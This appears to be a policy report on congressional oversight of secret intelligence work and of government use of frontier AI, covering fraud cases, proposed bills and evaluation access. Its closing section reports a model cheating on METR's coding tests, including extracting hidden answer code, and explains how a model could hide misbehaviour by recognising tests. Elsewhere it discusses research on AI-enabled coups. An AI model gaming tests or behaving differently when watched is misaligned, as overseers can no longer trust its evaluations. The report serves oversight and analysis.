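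The study measured officials' perceptions and covered mostly open agencies. The same pattern could also arise if presidents pay more attention to agencies that interest many committees. Overlap may be more harmful in secret work, where one committee often can't tell what another has demanded. But an extra committee is also more valuable when there are no reporters or interest groups to notice what the first one missed. The research therefore gives a stronger reason to improve coordination between the committees than to abolish some of them.

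The agencies complain that oversight is duplicated, burdensome and too concerned with tactical detail. James Clapper, a former Director of National Intelligence, supported independent oversight but said it could turn into "micromanagement", with members of Congress trying to do senior officials' jobs (Congressional Research Service). The agencies also answer to their inspectors general and the Director's office, so a single failure can bring requests from several overseers.

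The Senate's fiscal 2026 bill gives the complaint some support. At least eight of the 32 sections in its main title on intelligence require an agency to send Congress a report, plan, estimate or survey, and three of those sections require one every year. The bill would also cut the staff of the Director of National Intelligence, whose office would have to prepare several of these documents.

Crawford answers that secrecy gives the committee a "heightened responsibility" to question how the agencies work (House Intelligence Committee, 2026). Defenders of separate House and Senate committees also see some duplication as useful, because two groups may reach different conclusions from the same facts. The record supports them on the need to examine details, since the worst inaccuracies about CIA interrogation came to light through individual cables and dates, which a committee interested only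 in broad strategy might never have examined.

The complaint about routine reports is more persuasive. An annual report that nobody reads takes up officials' time and adds no oversight. Congress has partly accepted this, and the U.S. House of Representatives included a section in its fiscal 2026 bill to repeal "outdated or unnecessary reporting requirements". An expiry date on every new reporting requirement would also help, because members would have to decide whether they still wanted it.

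### David Rush and the gold bars

A fraud case in 2026 gave the committees an unusual reason to examine small items. David Rush, a former CIA official, admitted that he had made up classified programmes to divert nearly $200 million in government money, and agreed to forfeit $194 million (CBS News' *Ex-CIA official found with gold bars admits to sprawling scheme*).

The early reports described a fraud that depended on secrecy rules. According to the Washington Examiner's *Ex-CIA official stole $40 million in gold by making fake spy program* (2026), Rush created a fictitious special access programme, so even officials with the highest clearances couldn't routinely examine it. An intelligence official cited by the Washington Times (2026) said Rush presented the programme as a way to keep the government running after a disaster such as nuclear war. He used it to persuade a defence contractor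 to buy large amounts of gold.

Rush also asked the government directly for foreign currency and tens of millions of dollars in gold bars, according to court documents cited in IBTimes UK's *David Rush Gold Scandal*. Officials approved the requests between November 2025 and March 2026. When the CIA later conducted a review, it couldn't find the gold, and its director referred the case to the FBI. In May, agents searched Rush's home in Virginia and found about 303 one-kilogram gold bars, $2 million in cash and 35 luxury watches.

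The House Intelligence Committee cited the case when it approved its fiscal 2027 bill on 20 July. The bill, which also pays for wider use of frontier AI, would bar agencies from hiding financial information from the intelligence committees. It had not become law by early September, when PolicyRisk's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* still listed it as in committee. A long wait would not be unusual, since the previous year's bill passed the House only in December, attached to the annual defence authorisation act (House Intelligence Committee's *Crawford, Himes on House Passage of the FY26 Intelligence Authorization Act*, 2025).

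The ban would help if an agency cited a programme's access rules as a reason to withhold its accounts. It would do less about a fraud like Rush's, because he deceived the CIA too, and the agency couldn't have disclosed the theft before noticing it. The law already allows the committees to request financial information.

A better check would be to compare the list of programmes reported to Congress with the list of those receiving money. If Rush's programme was missing from the first list, the payments would have stood out. If it was on both, staff could have asked to see what the money had bought.

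Auditors could also use sampling. They sometimes draw random dollars instead of random records, which makes large payments more likely to be selected. The $194 million equals about 0.24 per cent of the $81.9 billion requested for national intelligence in fiscal 2026. If Rush had taken it all from a single budget of that size, a random sample of 300 dollars would have had about an even chance (1 − 0.9976³⁰⁰) of including at least one of his. If he had taken it evenly over four years, the chance in each year would have been about 16 per cent. The reviewers would also have needed access to the programme and enough scepticism to ask for more than paperwork.

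Two other provisions in the House bill may be more useful against such frauds. One would hold agencies accountable for failing to achieve a clean financial audit, which the law has required since 2014. The other would give the intelligence community's inspector general law enforcement powers. In July 2025, four months before officials began to approve Rush's requests for gold, the Senate committee had also proposed that inspectors general jointly review how the government manages special access programmes.

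### Who decides what the public may read

Publication is the committees' most severe sanction because it informs the reporters and voters whom secrecy excludes. The Senate can publish over a President's objection. Under section 8 of the 1976 resolution that created its intelligence committee, the committee votes to disclose the information and notifies the President. It may publish after five days unless the President objects personally and in writing, certifying that the threat to the national interest outweighs any public interest in disclosure. If the President does object, the committee may refer the matter to the full Senate, which debates it in closed session and makes the final decision.

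The Senate has apparently never used section 8 to overrule a President. For the CIA interrogation study, the committee negotiated with the executive instead. Using section 8 would have meant asking senators who had not read the files to override a security warning from the President. A rejected request could also have weakened the committee's position.

The House has a similar rule, which its intelligence committee used in January 2018, when the Republican majority voted to release a memo criticising the FBI's surveillance of a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. The FBI objected publicly, but President Trump approved the release. The rule was meant for disputes with the President, but it proved easiest to use when he wanted the information released.

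An individual member can also disclose secrets in Congress, where the Constitution protects legislators from prosecution for what they say. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read aloud from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee hearing. The chamber can still punish a member who does this, and the agencies could stop cooperating with the intelligence committee. This helps explain why Wyden, after decades on the committee, hints at secrets instead of revealing them.

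The executive has far more freedom to publish than legislators do, because it can declassify material that supports its position. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, the Senate's fiscal 2027 bill would require the Director of National Intelligence to notify the committees of certain declassifications. Members could then at least check whether the material left out something important.

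In Britain, the prime minister decides what the Intelligence and Security Committee must leave out of its published reports. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, the committee must send its reports to the prime minister before giving them to Parliament. It must remove anything that the prime minister, after consulting it, considers harmful to the agencies' work. The published report must state whether anything was removed, though readers may not be able to tell what is missing.

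The prime minister also influences when a report is published. The committee sent Boris Johnson its report on Russian interference on 17 October 2019 and wanted to publish it before Parliament dissolved for that December's election. He did not clear it in time, and the government said the usual checks took longer. He approved publication the day after the vote, but by then the old committee no longer existed, and Parliament did not have a new one until the following July. The report was published on 21 July 2020, seven months after the election.

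## Overseeing the government's own use of frontier AI

In most secret programmes, somebody inside the agency can explain how the equipment works. A committee with the right clearances can ask an engineer why a spy satellite can't photograph through cloud, for example. Frontier AI models are harder to explain because developers train them on large amounts of data instead of writing out rules for them to follow. Even the developers often can't say why a model gave a particular answer, so an agency that wants to be honest with its overseers may have no explanation to give.

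### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former White House lawyer, calls this problem the "double black box" in her 2025 book of that name. Secrecy hides the programme from the public and most legislators, and the workings of the model inside it are obscure even to officials who are allowed to see everything else. Deeks worries that officials who rely on such systems will find it harder to obey the law, make competent decisions, explain them and answer for mistakes.

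A security clearance gives a legislator access to secret information, but not an understanding of how an AI model reaches its conclusions. A committee can still answer many questions without that understanding. Suppose a model identifies a cargo ship as carrying missiles, and the Navy prepares to stop it. The committee could use logs, test results and interviews to find out what information the model received, how often it is right about such ships, who relied on its output and what else that person checked. Only the question of why the model picked out this ship depends on its inner workings. Similarly, a trainer can measure how often a sniffer dog is right even though the dog can't explain what it smelled.

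The missing explanation still matters. If the model misread a shipping document, an explanation would expose the mistake immediately, whereas a test could only show that the model makes such mistakes in, say, one case in fifty. That rate would not tell the ship's crew whether the model was wrong about their ship. Test results are also a poor guide to untested conditions, which are common in war.

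In one respect a model is easier to investigate than a human analyst. Investigators can run it again on the same material, change one detail and see whether the answer changes. An analyst who knows the outcome can't repeat the original judgement in the same way. This works only if the agency has kept the inputs and can still run the same version of the model. Investigators also need to run it many times, because a model can answer the same question differently each time.

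Oversight also depends on the agency's contract with its supplier. A developer may know about weaknesses that it hasn't disclosed to the agency, and the contract may not let the agency test for them. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that Pentagon policy did not require officials to collect lessons from earlier AI purchases, including on testing terms and data rights. Officials negotiating the next contract may therefore have to rediscover the same gaps.

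### Deeks's proposals and the objections to them

Deeks has proposed that Congress regulate the riskiest national security uses of AI partly as it regulates covert action. Under such a law, the President or another senior official would have to approve a high-risk use in writing, and the committees would receive notice. The person who signed would then be responsible for the decision and would have a reason to ask difficult questions first.

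The most obvious objection is that there are too many uses to review. Officials told GAO that, as of February 2026, the Defense Department had 378 AI "use cases", meaning specific situations in which it employs AI. A congressional aide who spent a working day on each would need about a year and a half, and no President could consider them all. Congress could limit the duty to uses above a risk threshold, but if the executive rated the risk, officials could avoid the duty by rating a use as low-risk. The rules for military cyber operations already have this weakness. Congress could reduce it by naming uses in the statute that the duty always covers, such as any system that helps choose people to kill or detain.

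The scope of an approval is harder to define for a general-purpose model than for a covert action. A covert action has an objective and usually a particular country, so a President can tell what a finding covers. An agency that installs a chatbot on a classified network may use it both to summarise newspapers and to compare possible targets on the same day. Approval of the model would therefore be a poor guide to the risk. The law would have to require approval for each serious use, and the agency would need records good enough to show when its staff had started a new one.

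Presidents may also sign without understanding what they are approving. A politician can judge whether overthrowing a foreign government is wise, but will usually have less idea whether an AI system's error rate is tolerable. This is a good reason to require test results with each request for approval, but a weaker reason to let a more junior official decide alone, because that official may not understand the error rate either.

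Supporters of rapid adoption would add that approvals take time in a war. Case-by-case approval would be too slow for decisions that must be made in minutes, but an official can approve a category of use months beforehand. Air defence crews don't need a presidential signature for each incoming missile, and an AI law need not require one for each use.

Deeks also looks for pressure from outside the usual oversight system, including from technology companies and allied governments. A company that supplies a model learns something about how officials use it and can refuse to support some uses. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, and in response the administration ordered agencies to stop using the company's models. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (14 October 2026) says the Pentagon's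 January 2026 strategy had already called for models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications.

This makes companies an unreliable check, since the department can look for a supplier with fewer conditions. One can also reasonably object in principle to letting a company's managers decide what an elected government may lawfully do, though this objection is most persuasive where the legislature has set its own limits. If Congress doesn't know about a use and has passed no rule on it, the contract may be the only restriction.

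### What the public knows about present use

Intelligence and defence agencies already use frontier models for secret work. Anthropic announced in June 2025 that agencies at the highest level of US national security were using versions of its Claude models built for classified settings. A month later the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. These announcements give little detail about what officials use the models for.

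GAO describes Maven, a military project that began in 2017 and automatically detects and identifies objects in images and video. It helps commands locate those objects and directs analysts to unusual activity in near real time. GAO also examined projects in automatic target recognition and in agentic AI (systems that can carry out a series of actions themselves). Many of the 378 use cases may involve older and simpler software, so the figure is not a count of frontier models.

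The Pentagon has asked Congress to raise the budget of its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which works on drones and other autonomous systems, from $225 million to about $55 billion. The new total would equal about two-thirds of the request for the entire National Intelligence Program. A committee that could once have treated the group as a small experiment would have to oversee one of the larger items in the defence budget, probably with the same few staff.

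Public lists of AI uses omit much of this work. The Defense Department is exempt from the inventory that other federal agencies must submit, as GAO noted in a review of generative AI. In 2022 GAO found that the department's own inventory left out classified activities. The good reasons for not publishing a list of secret systems don't apply to a classified list for the committees.

Intelligence agencies may also learn about new models before outsiders can examine them. The Senate's intelligence bill for fiscal 2027 would have the National Security Agency's Artificial Intelligence Security Center provide a secure place to test models before release, with the companies' consent. This would give the agency time to find security flaws, but it would also increase the agency's head start over legislators, who often learn about a model from academics and journalists who can't use it until its release.

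### The executive's own checks

The Pentagon has a set of ethical principles for AI and six "tenets" for applying them, which cover matters such as oversight, testing and monitoring. In 2022 it set out 64 tasks to put them into practice. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Military Times, 2026) reports that GAO found 29 of the 64, or 45 per cent, incomplete in April 2026.

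In February, the division responsible for this work had filled three of its ten authorised posts. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest while their office was reorganising. The department expects the military services and defence agencies to do most of the work on the 378 uses themselves. The division's three staff are supposed to provide guidance and help them coordinate.

Coordination had also faltered. A working council on responsible AI stopped meeting in late 2024 and did not resume until August 2025. Officials blamed other work, including guidance on generative AI. Four parts of the department said that, during the gap, they had run into problems that more collaboration could have eased. The council still had no charter setting out who was responsible for what or how often it should meet.

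The chief AI officer, whose office includes the division, reported directly to the Deputy Secretary of Defense until August 2025 but now comes under the lower-ranking Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The change may make it harder for the officer to get an admiral or a general to change a programme, although GAO does not say that it has done so.

GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives the results:

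- Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations.
- Four said the project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

Most respondents had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, which are non-binding guidance, and some projects were at an early stage. Identifying risks is a good sign, so the four officials who reported none may be the greater concern. GAO chose the ten projects, and they are too few to support an estimate for the whole department. Even if GAO had drawn them at random, four out of ten would be consistent with a true share of about 12 to 74 per cent.

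The Pentagon agreed with GAO's two recommendations, to write a charter for the council and to address the staffing shortage. KJZZ reports that it had not carried them out by 22 October, but that was only eight days after publication. It is more telling that GAO asked Congress to consider ordering the department to act on two older recommendations, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. One would settle which organisations are responsible for collaboration on AI. The other would put someone in charge of identifying the department's AI workforce, with a timetable, because the department will struggle to send the right specialist to a committee if it doesn't know who its specialists are.

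Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth defended the emphasis on speed in January, arguing that moving too slowly on military AI was more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". He has a point, since delaying an air defence system can also lead to deaths. But comparing those risks requires some idea of how imperfect a system is, which the department gets from testing and monitoring. GAO presents responsible AI as a way to speed up adoption, reasoning that troops will use a system sooner if they trust it.

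Cuts to the Pentagon's independent weapons testers are probably more serious. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it cut from 126 civilian posts (106 of them filled) to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). He said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that the law did not require, and estimated savings of $300 million a year.

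The order also ended contractor support within seven days, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. The office issued six rounds of redundancy notices between June and October 2025, before a temporary spending law paused such notices across the government. Staffing has since partly recovered.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 programmes on its list. Excluding military staff, the office had about one person for every 1.6 programmes when it employed 106 civilians, and would have one for every 5.8 with 30, some of whom do administrative work. The officers who assess individual programmes told GAO that they now had more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and that weapons with undocumented faults were more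 likely to reach troops.

Two smaller effects matter especially for secret programmes. When work stopped on a support contract, the office had trouble getting test data for about two months. It also lost some of the secure workspace that even cleared testers need to read classified files, which made it harder for the remaining staff to handle classified information.

These cuts affect all weapons, and most of the 173 programmes are probably not AI systems. But an AI targeting system especially needs a tester who can try it in bad weather, with damaged sensors and against an enemy trying to deceive it. Without that tester, a committee has to rely more on results from the developer or the unit that wants the system.

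### How an accurate briefing can mislead

Test results can also be true but misleading. Suppose an agency has a system that searches intercepted records for people involved in planning an attack, and officials tell a committee that it is 99 per cent accurate. They mean that it flags 99 per cent of the records it should flag (its sensitivity) and ignores 99 per cent of the rest (its specificity).

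The agency runs the system on a million records, of which 1,000 concern real targets. The system correctly flags 990 of these and misses ten. It also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 999,000 records, which is 9,990. Of the 10,980 flags in total, only 990, or about 9 per cent, are correct.

If b is the share of records that concern real targets, s the sensitivity and c the specificity, the share of flags that are correct is sb / (sb + (1 − c)(1 − b)). When real targets are rare, a small change in specificity greatly changes the share of correct flags.

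| Real targets in a million records | Specificity | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 990 | 999 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 99.99% | 990 | 100 | 91% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |

(Sensitivity is 99 per cent in every row.)

The briefing could mislead the committee even if the officials reported the share of correct flags. Suppose they tested the system on 500 real targets and 500 other records. It would flag 495 of the targets and five of the others, so 99 per cent of its flags would be right. The officials could honestly report this figure, yet about nine in ten flags in the agency's real files would be wrong, because targets are much rarer there. A committee therefore needs to know how common real targets were in the test and how common they are in use.

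Overall accuracy is no better as a measure. A program that never flagged anything would classify 999,000 of the million records correctly, making it 99.9 per cent accurate, but it would miss all 1,000 records it should have flagged.

Officials often answer that a person reviews every flag. If twenty analysts had one eight-hour day to review all 10,980, each flag would get about 52 seconds. Even if they rejected nine in ten of the false flags and kept every real one, they would pass on 990 real targets and 999 mistakes, so about half of the approved names would still be wrong. The committee could ask how often the analysts disagree with the system. If they almost never do, either the system is much more accurate than this one or the analysts are approving its flags without really checking them.

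Whether 9 per cent is acceptable depends on what happens to the people the system flags. It produces about ten false flags for each correct one, so the benefit of a correct flag must be at least ten times the harm of a false one. This is easily true if a flag means that an analyst reads one more document, but almost certainly not if it puts someone on a list for a drone strike. Missing the ten targets also does harm, and an agency that makes its system more cautious will usually miss more of them.

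A committee can check this without understanding the model by having its staff review a random sample of flags. Among 100 flags, they should find about nine real targets, rather than the 99 that the officials' figure of 99 per cent would suggest if taken at face value. The staff would need access to the underlying intelligence, and in some cases nobody will know yet whether the suspicion was justified.

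### What Congress has required and what it is considering

Congress has already made some rules for AI in intelligence and defence. A law from fiscal 2023 provides for guidance under which each intelligence agency keeps an inventory of its AI uses. The intelligence act for fiscal 2026 requires agencies to remove certain applications from national security systems, and the Senate Intelligence Committee now wants to extend that rule to products from companies on several US lists of restricted Chinese firms. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 requires periodic reports, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

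The Senate's intelligence bill for fiscal 2027, which has eleven sections on AI, would go much further. The committee sent it to the full Senate on 20 May 2026, and it was still pending there when the committee published its explanatory report on 5 August.

Its most useful provision for oversight may be section 705. Every six months, the Director of National Intelligence would have to tell the intelligence committees about any novel use of AI that an agency was considering for the following year. The classified reports would describe the risks, the safeguards, and the tests already done and still needed. Members could therefore object before a system was in use, as they can with a covert action.

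The section has gaps, however. An agency could devise and start a new use between reports, without the committees hearing of it in advance. A use counts as novel if it is missing from the agency's inventory, breaks a restriction in the inventory or is "high-impact", but the executive defines "high-impact" in its own policies, which it can rewrite. An agency could also replace the model behind an existing use and argue that the use was not novel, even if the new model behaved quite differently. Congress could close most of these gaps by requiring notice before deployment and counting a major change of model as a new use.

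Section 702, one of two sections on lethal force, would give the Director 60 days to review the intelligence agencies' policies on AI in lethal targeting and 90 days to review the processes they use in practice. The committees would get a report within 180 days. It would have to list the AI tools and their tasks, and state how much autonomy each tool has and whether a person must check its output before anyone else receives it. It would also have to explain whether users know a tool's limits, such as the date its training data end.

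Section 706 would require a label on any AI output that contributes to such targeting. The label would show which model the agency had used and for what task, and name a contact who could answer questions. It would have to stay visible to everyone who later handled the material. The labels would make the committees' work much easier, because staff could use them to find AI-assisted intelligence and sample it. Without them, a commander may be unable to tell whether a conclusion came from an analyst or a model.

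The bill includes rules for agentic systems, which may soon act on secret files as well as read them. The Director would have a year to review whether the agencies' access controls can handle software agents, including whether officials can trace an agent's action to a cleared person on whose behalf it acted. Until the review was complete, the Director could not let outside departments use intelligence agencies' information in their own agentic systems. This restriction gives the executive a practical reason to finish on time, which most reporting requirements don't. The Director would also have to consider rules for logging what agents do and reversing unauthorised actions.

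The provision on incidents would require agencies to track only cases in which someone or something compromised the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system. This standard computer security language clearly covers a hacker who steals a model, but it may not cover a model that works as designed and gives a confident wrong answer. The provision also does not require agencies to send the results to the committees.

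All of these rules would apply mainly to intelligence agencies, but a single operation can use AI in ways that fall under both the intelligence and defence committees. An intelligence agency may use one model to find a target, and a military unit may then use another to choose a weapon. The intelligence committees would learn how the target was found, while the defence committees would learn about the strike. The Senate Intelligence Committee already complains that barriers between military and intelligence special access programmes impede its oversight of space. It values one-time access to some military programmes, and wants an annual briefing on space at the highest classification level, with all the compartmented information available. A similar joint briefing on AI targeting would let members follow a decision from start to finish.

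The committee also wants faster clearances, or one-time access to secrets, for leading AI companies and researchers, so that the government can warn them about foreign spies. If the executive can clear a company's engineers quickly, it should be able to do the same for a few technical advisers to Congress.

### The Raskin and Garcia letter

Some members of Congress have asked about AI use without waiting for new law. *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026) describes a letter that Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House judiciary and oversight committees, sent to President Trump on 29 October 2026. They cited public reports that Trump had spent hours in December 2025 talking to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's xAI, and had asked it how Venezuelans would respond to the capture of President Maduro.

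Raskin and Garcia asked for a closed briefing by 11 November. They want to know how the White House preserves officials' prompts to AI systems and the responses, what its contracts with suppliers contain, how it protects the data, and whether any incidents have raised concerns.

The two members also cited two military cases as misuse of AI. In one, American forces hit an Iranian elementary school and killed 123 children. In the other, American forces prepared to intercept a ship they had misidentified, which the members say "could have easily precipitated a war with China". The letter does not establish what part AI played in the school strike, and its wording about that is conditional. An investigation would have to work out what the system produced, what the people involved already believed and whether they would have attacked without it.

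That is why the request about records is the most important part of the letter. Raskin and Garcia argue that the Presidential Records Act of 1978 covers the President's exchanges with a chatbot. If they are right, the White House must keep those exchanges, although the public normally couldn't see them until after his term. For agencies, the National Archives advises keeping AI inputs and results as records when officials rely on them for decisions or official business. Each agency decides when its staff have done so, and a query that an employee regarded as a personal convenience may not be kept.

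The two members have little power to enforce their request. They are in the minority, and in the House normally only the chair or a majority of a committee can issue a subpoena. Their committees also don't usually receive notice of secret operations. But the request at least creates a dated record that the White House knew Congress wanted the material, which would make its later disappearance harder to excuse.

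### The Super Intelligence Force and a government-run project

On 4 October 2026 Trump named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported. No committee has an obvious claim to oversee all of it. As Director, Clayton must keep the intelligence committees informed about intelligence activities, but work on AI policy or relations with companies might not count as intelligence. If the Force belongs to the White House, its staff may resist testifying, as presidential advisers often do. If other departments lend it people and money, the committees that oversee those departments can ask about those contributions, but they would not see all of the Force's work.

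Congress could settle this by naming a lead committee and requiring the Force to report its budget, staff and legal authority to that committee. Section 308 of the Senate's intelligence bill states that the Director of National Intelligence has no police, subpoena or law enforcement powers. If the bill became law, Clayton could not use that office to compel a company to hand over documents.

The oversight problem would be larger if the government built frontier models itself. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as people at all kinds of mental work. Such a project could concentrate knowledge of frontier models inside one classified organisation. Customers, investors and rival companies, who now have reasons to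 examine a developer's claims, would no longer see the most important work.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. It recommends more oversight of frontier projects and more technical capacity in both the executive and the legislature. It also recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and ensure that no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup. A single national project would make it harder to have several suppliers, so Congress would need to replace that safeguard.

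A committee's technical staff could test a secret project's AI model themselves, whereas the members of Congress who toured Oak Ridge in 1945 had no way to test the bomb. The staff could give the model tasks that the project's leaders had not chosen and compare the results with what the committee was told at its last briefing. They could do this at a secure terminal without holding a copy of the model, which would limit the risk of theft.

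The staff would need to be skilled and to stay long enough to notice changes from one version of an AI system to the next. Congress could give permanent technical staff to a committee whose members rotate, so that members don't become attached to the programme they oversee, as happened in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. These measures would not prevent a President from hiding a project in its early months, but a large project would be difficult to hide for long because it would need many advanced chips and a great deal of electricity.

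### What a committee should ask for

A committee can supervise the use of AI models without first solving the problem of explaining them. The following six items would let it judge most systems, but current law provides only some of them.

| What to demand | What current law supplies | What the Senate's 2027 bill would add |
|---|---|---|
| A list of every use, including classified ones | Intelligence agencies keep inventories, which their committees can request; the Defense Department is exempt from the government-wide one | Reports every six months on novel uses that intelligence agencies are considering |
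| The official who approved each use | The President's finding for a covert action, and periodic reports on lethal autonomous weapons; no general rule | A named contact for AI outputs used in targeting, who need not be the person who approved the use |
| Test results from realistic conditions, with the share of real targets in the test and in use | The test office's reports on the weapons it oversees | Details of testing for novel uses, and a review of the agencies' test methods |
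| The number of each kind of error and what it costs | Nothing specific | A single study of how frontier models could cause targeting errors |
| Every major change of model | Notice of significant changes to a covert action, which may not include a new model | The name of the model on targeting outputs, but no notice of a change |
| Incidents, including wrong answers that nearly caused harm | Reports of significant intelligence failures, which the agencies themselves identify | Tracking of security compromises, with no duty to tell the committees |

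## Getting access to AI developers' internal evaluations

The company that builds a frontier model learns what the model can do before anyone else. Its staff test the model during training, decide which weaknesses to fix and choose what to publish. A government institute may then run its own tests if the company agrees. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation both do this work. Legislators usually see only what the company or the institute passes on.

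Important details can disappear along this chain without anyone lying. Suppose a company's engineers tell the institute that a model refuses 99 per cent of dangerous requests in English but only 80 per cent in another language. The institute tells the minister that the safeguards worked in most tests, and the minister tells parliament that independent experts have examined the model. Members of parliament then have no reason to ask about the other language.

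### Company secrets and state secrets

| | Secret government programme | Developer's internal evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes it secret | An official, who must be able to describe the damage from release | The company, which normally needs no reason |
| How an outsider gets access | A clearance, a nondisclosure agreement and a need to know | A contract with the company |
| What the executive or company must tell Congress | Intelligence activities, covert actions and special access programmes | Nothing, under any general federal rule |
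| Who pays | Congress | Mostly investors and customers |
| Who checks from inside | An inspector general, who also reports to Congress | A safety team or board committee, which reports to the company |
| What outsiders can test for themselves | Almost nothing | Released models, but not internal ones |

US officials are not allowed to classify a document to avoid embarrassment, though some do, but a company can usually withhold a bad test result simply because it would hurt sales. Congress also can't threaten to cut a company's budget, though it can threaten to cut government spending on the company's products.

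Congress has stronger legal powers to demand documents from a company than from an agency. A company can't claim executive privilege, the President's asserted right to withhold certain information from Congress. If a company ignores a subpoena from a Senate committee, the Senate can ask a federal court to enforce it, under a law that mostly excludes officials acting for the executive. Committees generally don't accept trade secrecy as a right to withhold a document, though they treat it as a reason to handle the document carefully, and they still need to know which document to demand.

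Outsiders such as academics and journalists can also test a model once it is on sale, and may catch problems the company missed or didn't report. They can't do this with models that a company uses only internally. According to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*, OpenAI attributed most of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and code, to an internal research model it did not intend to release.

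### Three results from one test

In June 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published three very different estimates of how capable OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was at software work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR then estimated the model's "50% time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time.

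GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR (2026) had tested with the same basic setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test, or using methods the task forbids, instead of solving the problem. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer.

| How METR scores a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
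|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, leaving the attempt out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | None given; far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

In forty-hour weeks, these estimates range from about a day and a half of work to nearly seven weeks.

Suppose a model attempts twenty long tasks, solves eight honestly, cheats on eight and fails four. If testers count cheating as failure, the model has succeeded in 8 of 20 attempts, or 40 per cent. If they leave out the attempts where it cheated, it has succeeded in 8 of 12, or 67 per cent. If they count cheating as success, the figure is 16 of 20, or 80 per cent. The tasks fall beyond the model's 50% horizon under the first scoring rule and within it under the other two, although the model did the same things. Leaving out the cheating also reduces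 the evidence from twenty attempts to twelve, which makes the estimate less certain.

Each rule suits a different question. A company that wants a reliable programmer should count cheating as failure, because it would have to throw the work away. There is some reason to look at the higher figures when asking how capable the model might be if it ignores its instructions. A legislator worried about control may care more about the amount of cheating than about any of the three figures.

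The confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours allows only for chance variation under one scoring rule, and both of the other estimates fall outside it. A committee that received only "11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 40" would have an accurate quotation but would badly overestimate how much METR knew.

METR did not consider any of the figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's own safety framework. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on scores OpenAI supplied from other benchmarks. The conclusion may well be right, but it is less independent than the phrase "external evaluation" suggests.

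METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR had described the same terms in its earlier evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. There was an informal understanding that OpenAI would check the text only for confidential material, and METR says it did not change any conclusions or its tone as a result. However, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

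### What to ask for with any result

Legislators can find out whether a test's headline result means much without rerunning the test. Six questions would expose most of the problems, and METR answers most of those questions, at least in part, in its account of GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Question | Why the answer matters | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Which version of the model did you test? | The company may have changed it since | The final version, with access to another that METR calls "railfree" |
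| Were the safeguards on or off? | Tests with them on show what ordinary users can do; tests with them off show what might happen if someone got round them | METR had access to both versions, but its summary doesn't say which one produced each figure |
| How did you score the attempts? | The scoring rule can move the result more than chance does | METR gives all three estimates |
| How many runs failed, and did you leave any out? | A company could report only its best runs | Leaving out the cheating would remove all data for several informative long tasks |
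| Who chose the tests? | A company may avoid tests that its model would fail | METR, from its standard set |
| Could the model have recognised the test? | It may behave differently when it does | METR saw it reasoning about the test environment |

Without the question about failed runs, a company could easily mislead by truthfully reporting only a successful run. Suppose a model breaks its safety rules in four out of five runs. If the company runs the test ten times, the chance that the model follows every rule in at least one run is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent.

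A model's ability to recognise tests is harder to deal with. If a model misbehaves in a share m of ordinary tasks, but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises a share r of tests, testers will see misbehaviour in m(1 − r) of their runs. For example, if a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of ordinary tasks and recognises 80 per cent of tests, testers will see misbehaviour in only 1 per cent of runs. Nobody knows r precisely for a real model, so a committee can't simply divide the observed rate by 1 − r to find the true one.

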